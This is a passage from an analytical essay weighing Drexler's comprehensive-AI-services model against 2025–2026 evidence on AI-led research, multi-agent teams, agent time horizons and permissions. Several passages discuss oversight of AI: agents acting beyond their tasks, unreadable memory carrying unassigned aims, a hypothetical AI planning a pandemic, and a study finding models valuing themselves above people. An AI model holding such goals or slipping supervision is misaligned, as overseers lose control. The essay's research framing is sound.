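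These percentages measure shares of work, which may differ from shares of progress, because Claude could lead many routine experiments while people made the few decisions that mattered most. Anthropic used its own models to rate work described in Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists for comparing laboratories.

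Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code earlier in 2026, and the company's October securities filing put the share at over 90% in September. In the second quarter, Anthropic's average engineer contributed about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

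An analysis by METR (2026) helps explain why. How much code researchers produce depends on how much faster they can write it and how useful the extra code is. If both had increased greatly, output would have grown more than eightfold. AI may speed up coding only a little while extra code is very valuable, or it may speed up coding at least 23-fold while extra code is worth little without more of everything else.

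Suppose the second possibility is right, and a researcher who used to spend half the week coding now codes 23 times as fast. The researcher can cut coding to a sixth of the week and still write nearly eight times as much code. That leaves five sixths of the week for choosing experiments and interpreting results, about 1.7 times as much as before. A huge gain in one part of research can therefore produce a modest gain in the whole until AI can do the other parts too.

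AI shows signs of starting to do those other parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

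### Improvement without self-modification

Drexler can claim several successes. Claude does not rewrite its own weights while it works. People use one version to help train the next, then test the new version before release. Drexler also expected people's roles to shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results, and Anthropic's engineers now increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes. In 2019, he identified automated AI research as a leading indicator of accelerating progress.

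But Drexler expected many specialised tools to do the work. He described AI research as a set of loosely coupled tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and improving training methods, none of which requires universal competence. At Anthropic, however, Claude, a general model, takes part in nearly all the measured work. In one internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster, the kind of bounded job that Drexler would give to a specialised optimisation service. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made the code about 52 times as fast.

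The line between development tools and products has also blurred. Drexler saw little reason for an online translator to do the work of an AI developer. Today, a customer can ask Claude to translate a letter, and Anthropic's researchers can ask it to help build the next Claude. In one of his section summaries, Drexler calls AI agents "useful products, not necessary components" of automated research. He may be right that they aren't necessary, since somebody might have automated research without general agents. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so they are components in practice.

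Anthropic's general models increasingly do the work of developing their successors, though the process is still not a single system that changes itself while pursuing its own goals.

Removing people from AI research would not in itself refute Drexler, who thought basic research could proceed with very little human intervention because its outputs are building blocks with no direct effect on the world. People would still guide the development of applications, where they decide what the technology is for. This separation is much weaker for a general model, because a better training method can improve its translation, programming and hacking in one training run, before anyone has designed a particular application. Basic research, which he thought needed the least supervision, now produces most of the new abilities.

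### Would other abilities follow?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI could become able to do AI research without soon becoming superhuman at everything else, contrary to what many forecasts assume. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, so a data centre full of automated researchers might raise its models' scores for years while barely improving their usefulness outside it.

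Reed's main premise is that models become good at what they practise. They can pass the bar exam without coming close to being able to do a lawyer's job. He also describes a company whose engineers each spend about a week building a training exercise to fix a single failure in a frontier model, which doesn't look much like general ability spreading by itself. In programming, the text is the work, but for most jobs AI companies have plenty of text about the work and hardly any record of how people do it. For example, the internet has a lot of advice on raising money from investors but few complete records of anyone doing so.

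Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect learner needs data. Simulation wouldn't solve it either if nobody inside the data centre can tell whether a simulated success would work in the real world. On one coding benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the data doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers it to them. AI companies would therefore have to deploy their models throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, before those models could become superhuman at most things.

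This is a new reason to expect Drexler's order. If AI systems can only get the practice they need from deployment, broad automation must come before general superintelligence, or at least alongside it. But Reed's argument doesn't support separate services, since one model could learn from the records of every job.

The essay has drawn few replies. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that neural networks sometimes start to generalise suddenly after long training (known as grokking). More data might therefore bring little progress for a while and then a great deal, though nobody knows where the threshold is. The same reader suggested that companies could start with industries where deployment is cheap and collect their data there. Another commenter agreed with Reed and said the essay had clarified their doubts about rapid change.

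The objection about cheap deployment seems stronger. Reed's argument is most convincing for a data centre cut off from the economy, but the leading companies already sell their models to businesses while using them for research. They may never need to choose between the two sources of progress.

The Remote Labor Index also counts somewhat against Reed's view, because it covers plenty of work besides coding, and scores rose quickly. However, he could reply that developers bought or built practice material for these kinds of projects. METR saw no evidence that a lack of data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its measurements also mostly concerned tasks that are easy to check, where Reed expects progress anyway. A better test would be work that takes months to judge and leaves few records, such as running a restaurant.

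### How much this counts against the 2019 model

The 2019 model of comprehensive AI services did badly if read as a forecast that narrow services would cover most work before any system could reason generally. General AI models were solving unfamiliar puzzles when agents could do almost no freelance projects. By late 2026, general models were proving famous conjectures, while three quarters of American businesses used no AI.

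The critics did not clearly predict this order either. If a reader in 2019 had given the observed order a probability of 0.1 if services were the future and 0.3 if integrated systems were, the likelihood ratio would be 3 to 1 against services. These numbers are illustrative, but the second should be fairly low because Ngo also thought services would probably come first. The failed prediction therefore rested partly on an assumption that both sides shared. A reader also can't simply multiply this ratio by the one from contests between general models and specialists, because both depend on the same few general models.

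A defender could reply that Drexler's claim about order concerned agents. Drexler wrote that broad superhuman services "will (or readily could)" come before superhuman agents, and a system that solves a puzzle on request and then stops is not the kind of agent he meant. He also said that his account of automated research didn't assume its tasks would be automated in any particular order. These replies are faithful to the text, but they make his view harder to test. Almost any history is compatible with the claim that services readily could have come first, so it would be only weak evidence for his view if they did.

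Slow adoption is another possible defence, since old contracts, regulation and habit can delay automation long after the technology is ready. This probably explains some of the gap between what AI can do and what businesses use it for. But it can't explain why the best model failed on most of the freelance projects, where no employer had to reorganise anything, so limited ability also held automation back.

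A more promising defence returns to Ngo's higher bar, which is a single system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as any human. No system met that bar by December 2026, as the failed projects also show. AI might still replace people in most demanding jobs before any single system meets it. Drexler's claim that automated research comes before a superhuman general agent could also prove correct. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

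This defence creates a new difficulty, because if one general model provides most of the services, a model good enough to replace people in most demanding jobs is already close to Ngo's single system. In 2019, it was easy to imagine machines doing most jobs without any one machine being able to do more than a few. With one general model, broad automation and Ngo's system could arrive in the same year, or even in the same release, leaving little of the time to prepare that Drexler hoped for and Wei Dai doubted.

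## Does dividing work among several agents beat using one?

Shah forecasts that integrated systems will gradually take over tasks from structured ones. Multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages to do one job, offer an easy way to test this, because anyone with access to a language model can give the same job to a single agent and compare the results. If Shah is right, teams of agents should lose their advantage over single agents on any given task as models improve.

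The test is imperfect because most of these teams are copies of one model, so the agents divide the work but have the same abilities. If such a team beats a single agent, that is evidence that narrow roles and short tasks help, but only weak evidence that fields such as chemistry and law belong in separate models. A loss is also inconclusive, because a team of models with different specialties might have won.

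### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They gave six sets of tasks to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, or an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, or both. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, the tools and the overall limit on reasoning steps the same throughout.

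On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. In financial research, single agents succeeded on 34.9% of tasks and teams with an orchestrator on 63.1%. In a planning task set in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse. Teams whose agents worked separately succeeded 17.0% of the time.

Records of the agents' work suggest why. To research a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although any of them could have seen both immediately, so only the third agent did anything useful.

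The financial tasks resemble Drexler's example of engineering design, where the work has natural handover points. The Minecraft tasks are closer to the kind of work Ngo's essay describes, because each step depends on what came before. The results therefore give both men some support, and how much they favor either view depends on how much valuable work is of each kind.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. On a test of software repairs, where single agents averaged 52.2%, all four kinds of team did slightly worse. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked in software repair and command-line work. This would support Shah, because as models improve, single agents would pass the 45% threshold on more kinds of task.

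Two findings suggest the rule is only a rough pattern. On a set of office tasks, single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet debating teams reached 66.4%. The statistical evidence for the rule also depends on counting all 260 combinations as separate observations. When Kim and colleagues accounted for these coming from only six benchmarks, the term representing the 45% rule was no longer statistically significant.

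Teams with an orchestrator averaged about 28 turns per task and single agents about 7, even though both had the same limit on reasoning steps. Some of the teams' success in finance may therefore have come from doing more work.

### Five agents or five attempts?

If five agents discuss a maths problem and get the right answer more often than one agent does, the improvement may come from making at least five attempts rather than from the discussion. A fairer comparison would give one model five separate attempts and take the most common answer.

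Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies for this problem. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote among the five copies' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Before rounding, the extra attempts added 7.6 percentage points and the debate took away 3.1, leaving the 4.5-point apparent gain from debate. The vote also took much less computation, since it used only the first part of the debate.

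Across the whole audit, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than repeated attempts or single agents with a matched budget. Teams did worse on average in all eight studies that made such a comparison. In the ninth study, which compared systems of roughly similar cost, teams did better by 2.0 points. The audit could also compare teams with repeated attempts in 123 cases where teams had beaten a single attempt, and in 53 of these the advantage disappeared.

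Teams trailed repeated attempts by 5.1 points but trailed single agents on a matched budget by only 1.2, so they may be closer to equal than the overall number suggests. The studies also aren't a random sample. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and the comparisons from Kim and colleagues covered only software repair and command-line work, leaving out their strong result in finance. Even so, a published gain from teamwork means little unless the researchers gave the single model a similar amount of computing.

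In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents that each had part of the evidence did much worse than one agent that had all of it. Discussion should be more useful in this situation, where each agent knows something the others don't, as the departments of a company do. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and each problem had four candidates to choose from. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one. The single agent chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The team chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, which is worse than guessing, and every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of the problems. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, the team scored 0% and a single agent with all the evidence scored 100%.

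These are weak models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may share information more reliably. But Drexler wants to make services safer by restricting the information each one receives, and the experiment gives an idea of how much that could hurt their performance if they don't pass on what matters.

### What a summary loses

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a general reason to expect one agent to do better on the same budget. Suppose an agent with all the notes on a case sends a summary to a second agent, which gives the answer. The summary comes from the notes, so it can't contain more information about the answer than they do. The first agent could write the same summary and then answer exactly as the second would. The best possible agent with the notes must therefore do at least as well as the best possible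 agent with only the summary. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory.

The argument assumes that the second agent gets no new information, such as from a web search. It also assumes that the first agent uses its notes perfectly, which real models don't, so the question needs experiments.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in a row, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They used four models and gave both sides the same number of "thinking tokens", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent did slightly better, averaging 41.8% against 38.8% for the best kind of team. With 10,000 tokens, the gap nearly disappeared, at 42.6% to 42.3%. The team led by 37.0% to 29.0% with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for either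 side to reason usefully.

In the same study, a single agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 questions that a team working in sequence got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often its reasoning drifted from the question.

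Finally, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that the agents worked from. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, one agent still did better than the team, but at 70% the team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which seems closer to ordinary work, never put the team ahead.

### When a handover is worth it

Models also tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. An agent's context is the text it can draw on when deciding what to do next, and over a long job it comes to include everything the agent has read and written. A new agent starts with a clean context but has to rely on what the previous one passed on. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this trade-off mathematically and work out when a team should do better than a single agent.

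For a simple example, suppose a job has 20 steps and a single failure ruins it. Step i of an agent's run fails with probability 0.002i, so the first step fails 0.2% of the time and the twentieth 4%. One agent completes the job with probability

(1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.004) × … × (1 − 0.040) ≈ 0.653

Now suppose four agents do five steps each. Each agent's failure rate starts again at its lowest value and never exceeds 1%, so the agent completes its share with probability 0.9703. All four succeed with probability 0.9703⁴ ≈ 0.887. But the team also needs three handoffs. If each one succeeds with probability 0.93, the team completes the job with probability 0.887 × 0.93³ ≈ 0.713 and beats the single agent. At 0.90, its chance falls to 0.887 × 0.90³ ≈ 0.646, and the single agent is slightly better. The team and the single agent are equally likely to succeed when each handoff succeeds about 90.3%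 of the time.

The number of handoffs also matters:

| Who does the 20 steps | Chance of success if handoffs work 93% of the time | If they work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Two agents, ten steps each | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| Four agents, five steps each | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| Ten agents, two steps each | 49.0% | 36.5% |

With the less reliable handoffs, a team of two does better than a single agent, but a team of four does worse. Anchan and Sen derive a rule for long jobs in which the failure rate rises steadily. When the risks are small, the best number of steps per agent is roughly the square root of 2a/b, where a is the chance that a handoff fails and b is the increase in the failure rate at each step. In this example, the best number is √(2 × 0.07/0.002), or about 8 steps, with the more reliable handoffs and 10 steps with the less reliable ones.

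Teams have an advantage on longer jobs. If the job above had 40 steps, a single agent would finish it only 18.5% of the time, while eight agents with five steps each would finish it 37.6% of the time, even with the less reliable handoffs. The crossover is the job length at which a team starts to do better than a single agent. If an agent's accuracy didn't depend on how much was in its context, there would be no crossover, and every handoff would only make the job less likely to be finished. Anchan and Sen use the crossover to reconcile Tran and Kiela's results with the successes of teams on long jobs.

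Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, on the task of keeping a running balance through a list of transactions. Some entries cancel or release an earlier one and identify it only by a reference number, so a careless handover note can omit an amount that a later agent needs. They first measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy fell and how much damage a handover did. From this they predicted that a team of agents with five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. But they tested no lists shorter than 20, so they didn't check whether a single agent does better below the predicted crossover. They also used only one language model and one kind of task.

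In a separate test, they gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly got worse, but as the text got longer, it more often failed to put the answer on a final line in the format required by the instructions at the top. With the most text, it left out this line in 51 of 200 attempts, though the number was still right in 47 of those. Repeating the instructions next to the question might therefore remove some of the apparent advantage of teams.

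The model matches Shah's forecast quite well. As models get better at using long contexts, the crossover should move to longer jobs. Single agents would take over the jobs that teams do now, and people would use teams for even longer ones. But better handovers would move the crossover toward shorter jobs, and Shah's argument includes no reason why handovers wouldn't improve too.

It also shows that a team may beat a single agent for reasons that have little to do with separate abilities. The benefit comes from a clean context, which one agent can also get by writing itself a note, clearing its context and continuing.

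### What large teams do

Some of the largest teams avoid the overhead of discussion by communicating very little. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs do what they should. One agent writes the program, and software then lists the claims that the proof requires. Other agents work in parallel, each trying to prove one claim. An agent that thinks its claim can't be proved can ask for a change to the program, and the team keeps any finished proofs that still apply. Lean, a proof checker, determines whether each proof is correct.

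Gloeckle and colleagues compared this team with 16 agents that each tried to do the whole job independently. They counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 succeeded.

| Model | Independent agents | Team with divided work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The team won with Gemini 3 Pro but lost with the other three models, so a study that used just one model could have reached either conclusion. The team lost even though it was allowed more turns, up to 1,024 (128 agents with 8 turns each) compared with 512 in total for the independent agents. On harder programs, including sorting algorithms, the team kept making progress over hundreds of calls to the model, but Gloeckle and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

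A system by Meyerson and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen discuss, used a similar approach to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes a million steps. Each agent handled one step and received the exact position of every disk instead of a summary. Several agents voted on each step. No single agent could have kept going that long, but the agents together finished the puzzle without an error.

These teams can grow very large because no member has to understand the whole job. Teams that discuss their work seem to reach a limit much sooner. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns rises faster than the number of agents, and projected about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. When they tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more.

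The roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August 2026 may mostly have been doing separate jobs rather than working as a team. In WybeCoder and the Hanoi system, the agents do share a job, and they look a lot like Drexler's services, with bounded tasks and results that a person or a program can check. But their abilities still come from one general model, and the approach suits jobs with an exact specification, such as the Hanoi disk puzzle, better than jobs like a marketing campaign, which few clients could describe as precisely.

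### A market for specialists

Someone or something still has to decide how to divide the work, and *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) leaves this to a market. Each agent has instructions, a condition for when it should act, and a fixed bid. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions are met acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own action earns. An agent can therefore make money by leaving the job in a state where others will pay to continue. Agents also pay rent, and new agents with modified instructions replace those that go bankrupt.

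Qi and colleagues tried this on financial questions, where each agent could use only one of four tools. After 30 practice tasks, the group's score had risen from 45% to 60%. A single agent with the same underlying model and all four tools scored 45%.

They then added a generalist with every tool to the market, to see whether it would drive out the specialists. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but soon only one generalist was left. The groups specializing in company filings and in web search each grew to roughly five to eight agents.

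This supports Drexler's view that a system with every ability has no automatic advantage. But all the agents ran on the same frozen model, and the generalist had the same knowledge of finance as its rivals. According to Qi and colleagues, the generalist's instructions became broad and diluted, while the specialists' became more precise. This resembles the earlier finding that agents usually do worse when they have every tool at once. The market selected for narrow roles, so the experiment isn't evidence about models with narrow training.

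The gains are also less certain than the headline results suggest. On a mathematics benchmark, Qi and colleagues report that a population of limited agents scored 57.0% in its best run but averaged 43.9%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could attempt the whole problem. In finance, the population's average of 52.5% beat the single agent, but only the population had practised. A rival system whose agents also learned from experience scored 50%.

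### Copies or different models?

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of different models should have one advantage over a team of copies. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and every copy makes half of these errors. A vote among many copies can remove nearly all the other errors, but it can't get the error rate below 10%. A vote among different models might, if they don't share the same mistakes.

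Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue on theoretical grounds that systems of specialised agents should beat single models by a very large margin. They reason that a single model must compromise between tasks that pull its weights in different directions, while each specialist can be optimised for its own task. Their proof assumes that the tasks are cleanly separate and that a router almost always picks the right specialist. The first assumption is close to Drexler's claim that most knowledge comes in separate blocks, so the proof shows what follows from that claim but is not evidence for it.

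The experiments so far are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, another small general model, the models' errors overlapped less, but this raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

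In Kim and colleagues' tests, a weak Claude model directing strong ones scored 42%, while a team of only strong Claude models scored 32%. If this result holds up, it would help Drexler answer Ngo's worry about a powerful coordinator, because the coordinator could be the least capable part of the system. But the same arrangement lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Google's models.

Most of these mixtures combined general models of different strengths, so they hardly test Drexler's idea. WybeCoder includes a closer test, which combined GPT-5 with Goedel Prover, a model that specialises in proofs. This team solved 40.7% of the problems with up to 512 agents, while the team of GPT-5 copies solved 57.7% with up to 128. The result is evidence against modular services, but weak evidence, because it is a single result with one specialist.

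Two kinds of result would support modular services. The first is an advantage for teams over a single agent at equal cost that persists as models improve. A fair comparison counts the cost of every message and check, and lets the single agent make several attempts and clear its context. When Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini models with no limit on thinking, a single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of a team working in sequence. A study by Jwalapuram and colleagues is more favourable to teams. An expert designed a team, with separate agents for each investor, to work through investors' transactions buried in long tables of prices. The design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%, but it raised GPT-5's from 57.0% to 96.5% for about 16% more money. Ready-made frameworks that automatically organise teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the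 cost.

This example supports Drexler's view, because the stronger model gained far more and a person had specified the roles, which Ngo expected to make a system uncompetitive. Shah could reply that it shows only the first half of his pattern. Shah's forecast fails for this task if teams of later models are still clearly better or cheaper than those models working alone.

The other kind of result is a gain from using different models instead of copies of one model. Researchers could run the same job with one agent, a team of copies, and a team of separately trained specialists, all at equal cost. If the copies did as well as the specialists, bounded roles would be useful, but one model could still have all the abilities. For Drexler's 2019 picture to hold, the specialists would have to do better than the copies, even when the copies are of a newer general model.

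## Do deployed AI agents keep to bounded tasks?

We learn little about what a team or a single agent will do after a job ends by comparing how well they do it. The single general agent also has open-ended goals, which nobody can observe directly. But people can observe how long an agent works without human input, whether it keeps memories between tasks, whether its weights change in use, what permissions it holds, and whether it acts beyond its task.

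None of these is decisive alone. For example, a thermostat has no plans but can run for twenty years without human input, and an agent with an open-ended goal might need only ten minutes to copy itself to another computer. But if Drexler is right, limits on time, money and scope should mostly stay in place as agents become more capable.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurements come from METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

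chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less, so the horizon is much shorter for someone who needs more reliable work.

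Time horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

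METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can count as a long task if each repair reveals a new problem.

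A longer horizon is therefore evidence that models can do bigger bounded tasks. An agent that pursued a goal for months would need this ability, but a model can have the ability without having such a goal.

Some of the growth may also have been easier than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

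Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A program scores every answer, few tasks have a penalty for mistakes, and none involves other agents. These features also make the tasks unusually bounded, since somebody has decided in advance what counts as finished.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and less clearly defined tasks in November. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People call tasks like this open-ended because success is hard to define, but an agent doing one can still have a bounded goal, just as a student who may write an essay on any topic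 stops when the essay is done.

### Agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents used by the company's own researchers completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

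These rates are much lower than METR's horizons might suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's corresponding figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. As a rough check, fitting METR's kind of curve to the October rates, with OpenAI's two groups treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, puts 80% reliability at about 17 minutes. This extrapolates from only two points, but Naam's OpenAI figure seems plausible.

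People still intervene often in agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish between a researcher who rescues a confused agent and one who has a better idea halfway through. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Epoch AI had a similar experience when it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

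Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring can be long and autonomous, but it isn't open-ended, because the job ends when the training run does.

The total time agents spend working is also hard to interpret. In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of work, which could be two agents running almost around the clock or fifty agents each working for less than an hour. Two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times, so some of the total comes from running agents in parallel.

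Spending limits have loosened considerably. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. People who value agents this much have a strong reason to relax supervision that slows the agents down.

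Still, OpenAI's researchers seem to be giving agents more tasks while continuing to choose the tasks themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August, and people still decided which research to pursue. Drexler would expect this. It would count against his view if researchers gave their agents a standing instruction, such as to make the next model as good as possible, and let them decide what to do each day.

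The agents have broader permissions than a translator does. At OpenAI, they write research code, launch training runs and repair infrastructure, so they can affect the systems that produce their successors. But OpenAI has also taken permissions away. In August 2026, after early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work with the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of that lost computing power went to other models.

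OpenAI lost fairly little from the restriction because researchers had other uses for the chips. It would lose much more if only the restricted model could do the work, so its caution in August is only modest evidence that companies will keep such limits when they lose a lot by doing so.

### Learning without new weights

Drexler expected developers to separate learning from performing tasks by releasing fixed versions of their systems. The alternative is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. The leading companies still sell their general models as fixed versions, as he expected. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a separate version, in November.

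Developers now release new versions in quick succession. If a developer trained on last month's agent sessions and released the result this month, the model would learn from its work with a delay of a few weeks. Developers could still test the new version before release, which is the main safety advantage Drexler claimed. Recording how long experience takes to reach the weights, and whether anyone tests the updated model before release, would be more informative than asking only whether learning is continual.

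Rohin Shah raised a different problem in his summary of Drexler's report. A system can learn during use even if its weights never change, because it can store what it learns in an external memory and plan with it. Two years later he gave the example of an AI with the goal of starting a pandemic. It could make a plan, read genetics textbooks and keep learning until it was confident the plan would work, without having to practise and fail where people could see it.

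External memory is already common. ChatGPT can use details from earlier conversations, and coding agents often read notes they wrote in previous sessions. If a company's support agent writes down a lesson after every customer's problem, then after a thousand problems it may behave very differently from the agent the company tested. Both agents have the same weights, so a test of the weights alone would miss the change.

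One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them. A company can inspect a support agent's lessons, delete the bad ones or wipe the memory every evening. This kind of memory therefore fits Drexler's model better than hidden changes in a network would, as long as somebody reads it. Reading it all may become unrealistic if a thousand agents each write several pages a day.

Memory is also a weak sign of an open-ended goal. A bounded service works better if it remembers that a customer prefers short answers. Memory is more worrying if the agent uses it to carry an unfinished aim from one job into unrelated ones, particularly if no user gave the agent that aim.

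### Do models have goals of their own?

A stable set of preferences would be one sign that an agent could have a goal nobody assigned to it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and made it choose between them by answering only "A" or "B". To reduce the effect of wording, they repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

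If a model prefers x to y and y to z but also z to x, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can represent them. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The most capable models produced cycles in fewer than 1%, and they were more decisive than smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. They also report disturbing preferences, including cases where a model valued itself above people.

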